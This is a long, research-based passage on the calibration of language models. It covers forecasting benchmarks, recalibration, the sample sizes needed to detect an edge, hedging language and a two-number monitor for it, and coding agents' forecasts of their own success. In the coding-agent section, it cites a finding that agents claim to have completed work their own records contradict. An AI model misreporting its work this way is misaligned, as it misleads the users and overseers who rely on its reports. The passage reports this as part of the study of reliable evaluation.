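All four mean forecasts were too low. Hedging could be a cause, since moving high probabilities towards 0.5 lowers the mean when most trials finish. Pessimism about trials could be another, and there is some evidence for it. When Fezzi prompted the models to recall trial outcomes, 30% to 53% of the trials they labelled as terminated had been completed. Averaging across runs cannot be the cause, because these were single forecasts.

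DeepSeek's mean answer was similar to the other models', but it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.185 that a constant forecast at the true completion rate would score. Over six identical runs on 150 trials, its answers switched between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials.

Platt scaling improved DeepSeek's forecasts by making them less extreme. Multiplying their log odds by √3 would have pushed them further toward 0% or 100%. An operator therefore has to fit the correction to each model's own record and can't assume that all language models forecast too close to 50%. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so Fezzi replaced them with 0.5% and 99.5% before scaling.

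### How much recalibration can gain

Even a perfect correction removes only the reliability part of the Brier score. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without letting them search for news. They split the score of Claude Opus into its parts for events before and after a training cutoff:

| Events | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
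|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| After the cutoff | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score on later events from 0.193 to 0.181. The larger problem was that the model had trouble separating likely events from unlikely ones, at least without news. The four Claude models in the study beat a constant forecast of the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033.

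Claude Opus scored better on the later events, but their outcomes were less evenly balanced and so easier to score well on. The better score therefore doesn't rule out help from memory on the earlier events. Resolution fell from 0.048 on the earlier events to 0.034 on the later ones, as one would expect if the model had remembered some of the earlier outcomes, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

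Tournament results also support recalibration. On bots' forecasts from two Metaculus tournaments in early 2025, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. But in a later tournament, prize-winning bots that kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum tended to score higher than other winners. These findings are compatible because Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalises a wrong 99.9% forecast far more than a wrong 95% one. A bot can therefore benefit both from making its mid-range forecasts more extreme and from limiting how close its forecasts get to 0% or 100%.

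### How many questions show a real edge

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, present a benchmark for AI agents that forecast Polymarket questions, and calculate how many resolved questions it takes to show that an agent is better than the market. An agent's edge on one question is the market's squared error minus its own. With market price b, forecast p and outcome x,

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p)

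Only x is uncertain. If the event has a true probability of q, the variance of the edge is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power therefore needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α²

questions, where α is the true average edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events are even bets (q = 0.5) and that the agent typically differs from the price by 0.15, which gives n ≈ 0.139/α².

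| True edge in Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

An edge of 0.02 would be exceptional under these assumptions. An agent that always states the true probability and differs from the price by 0.15 has an expected edge of 0.15² = 0.0225. If the true probability is instead about three quarters of the way from the price to the agent's forecast, the expected edge is about 0.01. In the paper's simulation of 350 questions, the best agents had measured edges of 0.003 to 0.005, none of which were significant.

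The number of questions needed also depends on which questions are used. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which makes the scores less noisy. Dominus's confidence interval for the superforecasters implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, compared with 0.15 in the Foresight Arena calculation. At the smaller standard deviation, about 65 questions would be enough to detect an edge of 0.02. But a forecaster can rarely gain much on a question whose price is already close to 0 or 1.

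The variance formula also applies to recalibration, with the raw forecast replacing the market price. For the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions, it gives a standard error of at most 0.004, and probably nearer 0.003, for the gain from extremizing. The gain of 0.0064 is therefore about two standard errors above zero, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

### Slow outcomes and shared causes

Two years after the superforecasters answered their round of questions, only 57 of the 90 market questions had resolved. Questions that resolve early are an unrepresentative sample, because a question like "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve to yes at any time but usually resolves to no only at the deadline. An early check therefore includes too many events that happened, which makes well-calibrated forecasts look too low. An operator can avoid this by scoring only questions whose deadline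 has passed, but that takes longer, and the operator may be using a newer model by then.

Many questions also share a cause. For example, one interest-rate decision can settle a dozen markets. The 1,610 questions in Alur and colleagues' second test set come from 322 markets, each used at five dates, so a surprise in one market affects five scores. If the scores within a market have a correlation of 0.5, the set carries about as much information as 537 independent questions. On this set the market beat the AIA Forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.1106 against 0.1258 and a p-value of 0.057. The paper's bootstrap resampled single questions instead of whole markets, so the true p-value is probably higher.

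Testing more models on the same events doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of different Claude models had an average correlation of 0.53 on events before the cutoff and 0.75 on later ones, so when one of these models misjudges a new event, the others usually do too.

### Answers that leak into forecasts

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events as if the outcome were unknown, but the model's search results may then contain the answer. When Alur and colleagues searched for a company's share price with a cutoff of July 2024, the search service returned the price from July 2025, because the page contained a live price display. They used an AI judge to flag such leaks, checked 502 cases by hand and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cutoff. Removing all flagged responses barely changed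 the Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

The rate can be higher in other systems. With OpenAI's open model OSS-120b, 17% of searches leaked information. Because each forecast draws on several searches, the leaks affected 57% of questions. The model appeared to beat every other one tested, but Alur and colleagues dismissed this result as illusory.

Data supplied with the question can also reveal the answer. For a trial that stopped early, the registry's enrolment figure is the number of patients who had joined by then. Fezzi found that ranking trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment placed a random completed trial above a random stopped one 75.5% of the time, while planned enrolment alone did not help distinguish them. Leaving out the enrolment figure reduced the models' accuracy slightly.

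Memory was a bigger problem, because the models could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials when shown only the trial's design, without its name or number. Fezzi therefore collected 136 more trials whose final status appeared only after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Claude ranked a random pair correctly 72% of the time on these, compared with 90% on the original set, and the other models did so 57% to 65% of the time. The mean forecasts and Brier scores in the table above come from the original set, so they may not show how well calibrated the models are about trials still in progress.

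Some of that drop may have other causes, because the newer trials were of a different kind and only 35 of them had stopped. Fezzi tested whether memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 by comparing trials that ended before and after each model's training cutoff. If it did, the lead should have been largest on trials that ended between the two cutoffs, which only Claude's training data could include. The lead was smallest on those trials, at 1 percentage point, and reached 24 points on trials that ended after both cutoffs. Only nine of the trials in that later group had stopped, however, so the size of the 24-point lead is very uncertain.

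Recalling past events wrongly may harm a model's forecasts more than not recalling them. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models about past events and then about similar future ones. A model's squared forecast error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten most similar past events that it recalled wrongly. The increase was only a third as large for each event that it did not recall at all. The study is observational, so poor training data on a subject could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts.

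Forecasts of events that have not yet happened avoid all these leaks. Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets in August 2025. It scored 0.1002 on the 64 markets that closed within days, while the market prices scored 0.1111 (lower is better), but the sample was too small to show that the system was better. Without search, it scored 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

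## Words of doubt in ordinary answers

Alur and colleagues could measure the AIA Forecaster's hedging because every forecast was a number. Most answers from deployed assistants contain no number and express any doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". An operator can still check such answers in aggregate by finding the hedges and assigning each one a probability.

### Finding the hedges

The simplest tool for finding words of doubt is a word list. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of clinical notes drafted by AI, used a list of 536 terms. Three reviewers marked 386 of them as adding uncertainty, 46 as adding certainty and 104 as neutral. Their agreement was 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching for listed words takes little computing power and always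 gives the same result, but it ignores context. For example, a list that includes "may" would flag "You may take two tablets a day", where the word gives permission and doesn't express doubt.

A language model can take context into account when extracting hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a small Gemini model for this and compared its results with 300 samples they had annotated by hand. The model found all the hedges, and 97% of those it reported were real. But Liu and Cohan had told the models under test to use at most one hedge per sentence, so hedges may be harder to extract from ordinary prose.

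### From words to probabilities

Weather forecasters start with a percentage and use a fixed table to put it into words. In the National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast*, "slight chance" of rain means 20%, "chance" means 30% to 50% and "likely" means 60% or 70%. From 80% upwards the forecast has no qualifier, so even plain "rain" has a defined meaning. Anyone checking the forecast can go back to the percentage. When a chatbot writes "likely", there is usually no recorded number to go back to, and no table defines what an unhedged answer means.

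Another National Weather Service page differs slightly from the official table, giving "slight chance" as 10% to 20%. Readers' interpretations vary much more. *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?* examined 8,900 tweets from the service's local offices and found that they mostly used words and seldom numbers. Two public surveys then showed that people interpreted the most common words very differently.

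A newer kind of lexicon records this disagreement. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, give each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single value. They put a phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home", and had three small language models rate each sentence three times for how confident it sounded. To these scores, up to 180 per phrase, they fitted a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

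mean μ = α/(α + β)  
variance = μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1)

A phrase with α = 16 and β = 4 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so readers roughly agree on its meaning. With α = 1.6 and β = 0.4, the mean is still 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.23. If readers act on the probability they perceive, their expected Brier score on an answer is (μ − x)² plus the variance, so the vaguer phrase makes the score about 0.05 worse even though its mean is the same.

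The raters were AI models. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), but the prompt included reference values from that study, so this was not a fully independent check. The study also discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for their confidence level, which makes readers look more unanimous than they are. It produced a small model that converts a hedged sentence into a score with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when prompted to do the same job.

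What a phrase conveys to readers may differ from how often the answers containing it are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of 115 phrases from human ratings, then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's record of right and wrong answers. These are some of the values for science questions:

| Phrase | Human readers | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
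|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The zero for "likely" is hard to take literally and probably rests on few answers. But on school mathematics, the human table did worse than chance at separating GPT-4o's wrong answers from its right ones. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it assigned more doubt to the wrong one only 41% of the time, counting ties as half. Fitted values raised this to about 60%. An operator who wants to turn words into probabilities therefore has to fit the values to each model's own graded answers, as with numerical forecasts.

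### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* measured the doubt that models express unprompted. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that left out its subject. For example, one complete question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the reduced version asked only about "this chief". The instructions asked for accurate, concise answers and did not mention uncertainty.

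Two raters sorted the wording into three levels. "Hedged" covered expressions such as "I think" and "might", and "assertive" covered words such as "definitely". The middle level, "qualified", included "likely" and "generally" but also every plain statement, so some answers counted as unhedged did express mild doubt. The raters' first attempt gave a kappa of only 0.50. They reread the definitions, scored the wording again and agreed on all 359 answers that both had coded.

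Despite their agreement, both raters had been mislabeling requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit moved 247 clarification requests and refusals into a separate category. Under the corrected labels, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% on complete questions.

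Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge, with the share ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). When the question left out its subject, 27.3% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% when the question was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the answer.

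The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The usual measure of how well a signal separates two groups is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a useless one. Based only on whether a hedge is present, the wrong answer shows more doubt in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22% of pairs, and the right answer does in 8%. The other 70% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The study reports 0.56 when all three levels of wording are used.

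Hedges help very little in judging a single answer. The chance of error is 64% when an answer is hedged, up from 40%, but a user who checked only hedged answers would find only a quarter of the errors. On average, though, wrong answers are clearly hedged more often than right ones. In a regression that allowed for repeated questions and models, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 3.93.

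These figures apply to five open models at their lowest reasoning settings or with reasoning switched off. Prompts matter too. Tao and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain raised its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.60 on one set of general questions and from 0.76 to 0.81 on a harder set. Editing the system prompt is therefore likely to change the hedging.

### Whether models use the words consistently

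Large models interpret uncertainty words fairly consistently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people had in older studies, but gave most of them higher values. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Someone who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore picture a smaller risk than the model associates with the word.

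In a second test, each model chose a word for a given number and, in a separate query, converted that word back into a number. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four small models, the average difference was more than the 25 points they would have averaged by always answering 50.

Describing a forecast is harder than defining a word. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same input. Its likelihood phrases followed the order of the true probabilities almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but its certainty phrases scored 0.37, or 0.57 under another definition of uncertainty.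 All nine models kept to a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", however precise the prediction was. This systematic hedging cannot be detected from a single answer.

Liu and Cohan tested whether words of doubt match a model's own confidence. They measured the model's confidence in a sentence as the share of further sampled answers to the same question that did not contradict it. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over all sentences containing it. GPT-5's averages differed from its confidence in new sentences by 0.11 within the same task, but by 0.26 on other tasks. Across the 13 models, different phrases also tended to have similar averages.

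Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this similarity came from including "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for every model. Whether a model hedges is therefore often a more consistent signal across tasks than which hedge it uses.

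Training can improve the match between a model's expressed uncertainty and how consistently it gives the same answer. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measured this match on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with ordinary prompts, and at most 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. Further training raised the best score to 0.79. The training examples used a fixed table to convert measured consistency into words, with 55% to 70% becoming "likely" and anything above 90% becoming "certain". Even a perfect match would not make the words reliable, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

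### A monitor with two numbers

Since the presence of a hedge is more dependable than its exact wording, an operator can monitor systematic hedging without converting words to probabilities. Two numbers are enough:

H = hedged answers / all answers  
G = error rate of hedged answers − error rate of unhedged answers

H shows how often the system expresses doubt, and G shows whether that doubt tracks error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, H was about 17% and G about 24 points. An operator can calculate H for all traffic because it doesn't require outcomes, but G requires a sample of graded answers.

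Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers in March and 1,000 in June, and 80% are right in both months. Between the two, an update doubles the number of hedged answers. The table shows two ways this could happen:

| | March | June, extra hedges unrelated to error | June, extra hedges on riskier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong among hedged | 60 (40%) | 85 (28%) | 120 (40%) |
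| Wrong among unhedged | 140 (16%) | 115 (16%) | 80 (11%) |
| H | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| G | 24 points | 12 points | 29 points |

In the middle column, 125 of the 150 extra hedges fall on right answers. One such answer might read "The filing deadline is probably 30 April". The date is correct, and a careful adviser could well have written the same sentence, so a reviewer would have no reason to object. Yet users now learn half as much about the risk of error from a hedge as they did in March. In the last column H has also doubled, but users are better off because unhedged answers have become safer to rely on. H alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

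H needs a much smaller sample than G. Detecting the rise in H from 15% to 30% takes about 118 answers from each month, by the earlier formula for comparing two periods. Detecting the fall in G from 24 points to 12 takes about 1,530 graded answers from each month, because the hedged group is small and its error rate is noisy. Showing only that G is above zero would take about 230 independent answers, given the rates from *Wrong with Confidence*. A practical arrangement is to track H continuously and grade a larger sample when H changes.

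H can also change because the traffic changes, since more medical questions will usually bring more hedges, or because an updated AI judge codes hedges differently. Topics can distort G too. If a system hedges every medical answer and no others, and medical questions are harder, G will be positive even though the hedges cannot separate good medical answers from bad ones. The operator should therefore calculate both numbers within each type of request.

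### Caution where errors are costly

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that their score penalises models for avoiding extreme phrases, even though a doctor or engineer who is probably right may have reason to sound cautious when a mistake could do great harm. When they grouped their scenarios by stakes, from restaurant tips to floods and cancer, they found no consistent effect on calibration. This gives little support to the idea that the models were adapting their caution to the stakes.

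The objection is right about H. A hedge that prompts the user to check an answer is worthwhile when the probability of error times the harm from an unnoticed error exceeds the burden of checking. If the harm is 20 times the burden, hedging is worthwhile above a 5% chance of error. A well-designed medical assistant might then hedge most of its answers, and most of the hedged answers would be right. So no single value of H is correct for all uses, and the operator has to judge it against the stakes of each task.

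Even when the stakes are high, G should be clearly above zero, meaning that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Otherwise users cannot tell which answers to check first. The exception is a task so risky that every answer exceeds the threshold. The assistant should then hedge every answer, which leaves G undefined, and one standing notice would be as informative as the separate hedges. Vague wording can also be unsafe, since calling a very likely cancer "possible" could delay treatment.

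Operators should also count safety warnings separately from doubts about the answer. "Never mix bleach and ammonia" is a warning but expresses no uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, between 90% and 99% of answers to safety questions contained a caveat, depending on who the user claimed to be. If those caveats counted as hedges, almost no unhedged answers would be left for comparison.

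## Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and checks its work until it reports that the task is finished. If a user asks how likely it is to fix a particular bug, it can give a probability such as 70%, and automated tests can show soon after the run ends whether the bug was fixed. The prediction can therefore be scored like a rain forecast, which is much harder to do with a "probably" in a chatbot's answer.

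### Where the comparison with rain breaks down

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent affects the outcome it forecasts, because it does the work itself. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) therefore defines the correct forecast for one fixed agent, as the share of runs that would succeed if it were restarted many times from the same point. A new prompt or a longer time limit can change that share, which makes earlier outcomes less useful for predicting later ones.

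An agent's forecast can also determine which outcomes a team sees. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models paid coding tasks that they could decline, and found that the models' stated probabilities of success strongly predicted their decisions. A team that lets its agent decline tasks never learns whether the agent would have succeeded at them. Runs that someone stops early also lack an outcome. Counting them all as failures is pessimistic. Raghu and colleagues derive a more exact correction, but it assumes that the reason for stopping was unrelated to the run's chance of success. That assumption holds when runs stop at a fixed budget, but not when someone stops them because they look hopeless.

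Coding runs are also long, and there are fewer of them than weather forecasts. A software team may score a few hundred runs a month, while Bickel and Kim collected nearly 400 rain forecasts a day.

Whether a run counts as a success depends on how it is judged. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI. The automated pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, even after adjusting for the fact that they rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed. An agent that predicted the test results perfectly would therefore look about 24 points overconfident to someone who wanted code fit to merge. The gap may be different now, since the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance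 to respond to feedback. An agent's own report can't replace a test, because *AgentSWE* (2026) found that coding agents claim to have completed work when their own records contradict this.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software. The reference solutions changed 107 lines in four files on average. For each task, a separate agent running the same model as the one doing the work estimated the chance of success:

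- Before the work, it could read the code but not run or change anything.
- During the work, it saw the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change, either with an ordinary prompt or with one telling it to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
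| Mean forecast after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's 55-point gap after ordinary review is about 13 standard errors, so 100 tasks were more than enough to establish it. All nine Brier scores for these forecasts were worse than the score for a constant forecast of 50%.

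Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, for example because the tests demand details that the instructions never mention. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the agents failed all of them, GPT would have succeeded on 50% of the other 70, Claude on 39% and Gemini on 31%, still well below their average forecasts. Some broken tasks instead have tests that are too lax, which would make the true success rates lower than the measured ones.

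For all three models, the AUROC was higher for forecasts made before the work than for those made after ordinary review. The AUROC here is the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change anchors the reviewer because it looks plausible and draws attention away from what makes the task hard. Before starting one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy implementation, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82%, but the change failed.

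The evidence for this pattern is weak. Claude's AUROC had overlapping 95% intervals of 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. If early and late forecasts were equally good, the early ones would still come out ahead for all three models at least one time in eight. Even the early forecasts were poor, particularly Gemini's, which barely distinguished one task from another.

Average confidence fell during the work. Claude's dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, so for a while it was close to the true success rate of 27%. But the forecasts hardly distinguished successes from failures, and confidence fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded. Gemini did get better at telling the two apart, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

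Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. They asked ten models for a forecast after every tool call on 499 easier tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. Kaddour and colleagues told the agent in their prompt to watch for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Both studies found overconfidence at the start, but whether confidence rises or falls during a run may depend on how the prompt is worded.

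### Asking the agent to look for bugs

The bug-hunting prompt lowered the average forecast of success by 12 to 15 points compared with ordinary review. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and the fix failed. Bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

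When forecasts are too high, lowering all of them improves calibration, even if the agent has found no bugs. To test whether searching for bugs also helped agents tell failures from successes, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far forecasts fell on successful and failed runs. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt added no information. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that the search helped those two models, though neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

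For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews required no extra reviews and gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. The 0.01 is suspiciously low, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.04 or more by chance on 100 tasks with this success rate. The correction may have been fitted to the same tasks it was tested on.

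### Training confidence on the outcomes of runs

A developer can train the agent to forecast better instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping), and none involved coding.

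At each step, the agent chose an action and stated a confidence c from 0 to 1 that the whole run would succeed. When the run ended, its outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, became the label for every step, and each step earned the reward

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

The reward for confidence is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast, so it favors reporting the probability of success that the agent actually believes. The agent attempted each task six times, and training reinforced the attempts that earned more than the average of the six. Training also rewarded completing the task and stating confidence in the right format, and it included a small term that kept confidence from collapsing to one value or to the ends of the scale.

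In ALFWorld, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs lasted longer, and the agent's average confidence fell toward that rate, from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Always forecasting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

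The agent learned something beyond the base rate. Over the first three steps of a run, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara also compared attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty, and found no significant improvement. The agent had become better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. In TextWorld it also got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, though only in the first few steps, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26% at the same time.

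Comparisons over whole runs can be misleading because long runs usually fail. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor given only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The live results come from one training run per version of the reward, and those from WebShop were inconclusive. Nobody has shown that the method works on large models or long coding tasks.

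Developers with access to a model's weights can also predict its success from its internal activations instead of its stated confidence. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, fitted a predictor to the activations of small coding models. For the largest model, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 for one based on the probabilities of the words in the output.

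### What 200 scored runs a month can show

Suppose a team scores 200 runs a month, and the agent gives each about a 70% chance of success. If the runs were independent, the formula for testing one stated probability gives 80% power to detect a true success rate about 9 points below the forecast. But several runs usually share a code base, and a confusing build system or missing documentation can cause all of them to fail. With 20 code bases, ten runs on each, and a correlation of 0.2 between the forecast errors of any two runs on the same code base, the effective sample size is 200/2.8, or about 71.

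| Fault to detect with 80% power | Independent runs | Ten runs on each of 20 code bases |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate below the forecast of 70% | 9 points | 16 points |
| Fall from 70% in the previous month | 13 points | 22 points |

In one month, the team could easily detect overconfidence of 34 to 55 points, the range that Kaddour and colleagues measured after ordinary review, but not a drift of five points. The team also could not tell whether a new prompt had raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62, because the margin of error would be about 0.08 either way, even with independent runs.

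An uneven spread of runs makes matters much worse. For code bases with different numbers of runs mᵢ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ (Σ mᵢ²/n − 1)

where ρ is the correlation and n is the total number of runs. If one code base supplies 110 of the 200 runs and nine others supply ten each, the factor is 13.8 and the effective sample size is only about 14.

Collecting runs for longer helps little if the code bases stay the same. A year of 2,400 runs on the same 20 code bases gives about as much information as 97 independent runs, while 200 runs spread over 100 code bases give as much as 167. These figures apply to a team that wants to know how the agent will do on code bases in general. A team that cares only about its own 20 can compare each one's results from month to month. If the differences between code bases are stable and each supplies the same number of runs every month, those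 differences cancel out, and the team can detect a monthly fall of about 12 points instead of 22.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Success rates differ greatly between kinds of task. The largest model that Mammen and colleagues tested completed 33.5% of tasks using Bash (typed system commands), 51.0% of Python tasks and 71.3% of database queries in SQL. Suppose an agent with these success rates gives every task a 60% chance, and its users bring it more Bash work and less SQL:

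| | Success rate | Share of runs in March | Share of runs in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 33.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Python | 51.0% | 30% | 30% |
| SQL | 71.3% | 50% | 20% |
| All tasks | | 57.7% succeed | 46.3% succeed |

The gap between forecast and success grows from 2 points to 14. With 200 independent runs, a gap of about 7 points triggers the alarm, so the team would wrongly conclude that the agent had become overconfident. It was just as overconfident on Bash in March, but its underconfidence on SQL kept the overall gap small. If the agent had been calibrated on each kind of task, its average forecast would have fallen along with its success rate, leaving no gap. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like a change in calibration only when the agent is miscalibrated by different amounts on different tasks.

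Splitting the record by task type reveals this at once, because the gap within each type is the same in both months. The drawback is that only 40 of the 200 runs in June are SQL tasks. Reweighting keeps a single overall figure by combining June's success rates with March's shares:

0.2 × 33.5% + 0.3 × 51.0% + 0.5 × 71.3% = 57.7%

If forecasts vary, the team has to reweight them in the same way. Each SQL run in June counts 2.5 times and each Bash run 0.4 times. These unequal weights reduce the effective sample size from 200 to about 123, before accounting for shared code bases. Reweighting also can't handle a kind of task that was absent in March.

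The mix of tasks can also change within a type, for example if the SQL tasks get harder. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length does not fully solve the problem. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The company cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to the agents, so the rise can't be attributed to improved ability alone, even among tasks of similar length.

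Using identical tasks removes this doubt, which is why *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. A team can do the same over time by rerunning a sample of old tasks from the original state of the code whenever its monthly figures change.

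## Two periods of degraded quality in Claude, 2025 and 2026

A coding agent can also get worse because of a fault on the provider's side, which users can't inspect. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when this happened. In August and September 2025, server bugs affected several Claude models. In March and April 2026, three changes to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made its work worse. Both times, users complained for weeks before the company's engineers found the causes.

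### Three server bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs of 2025, which overlapped in time.

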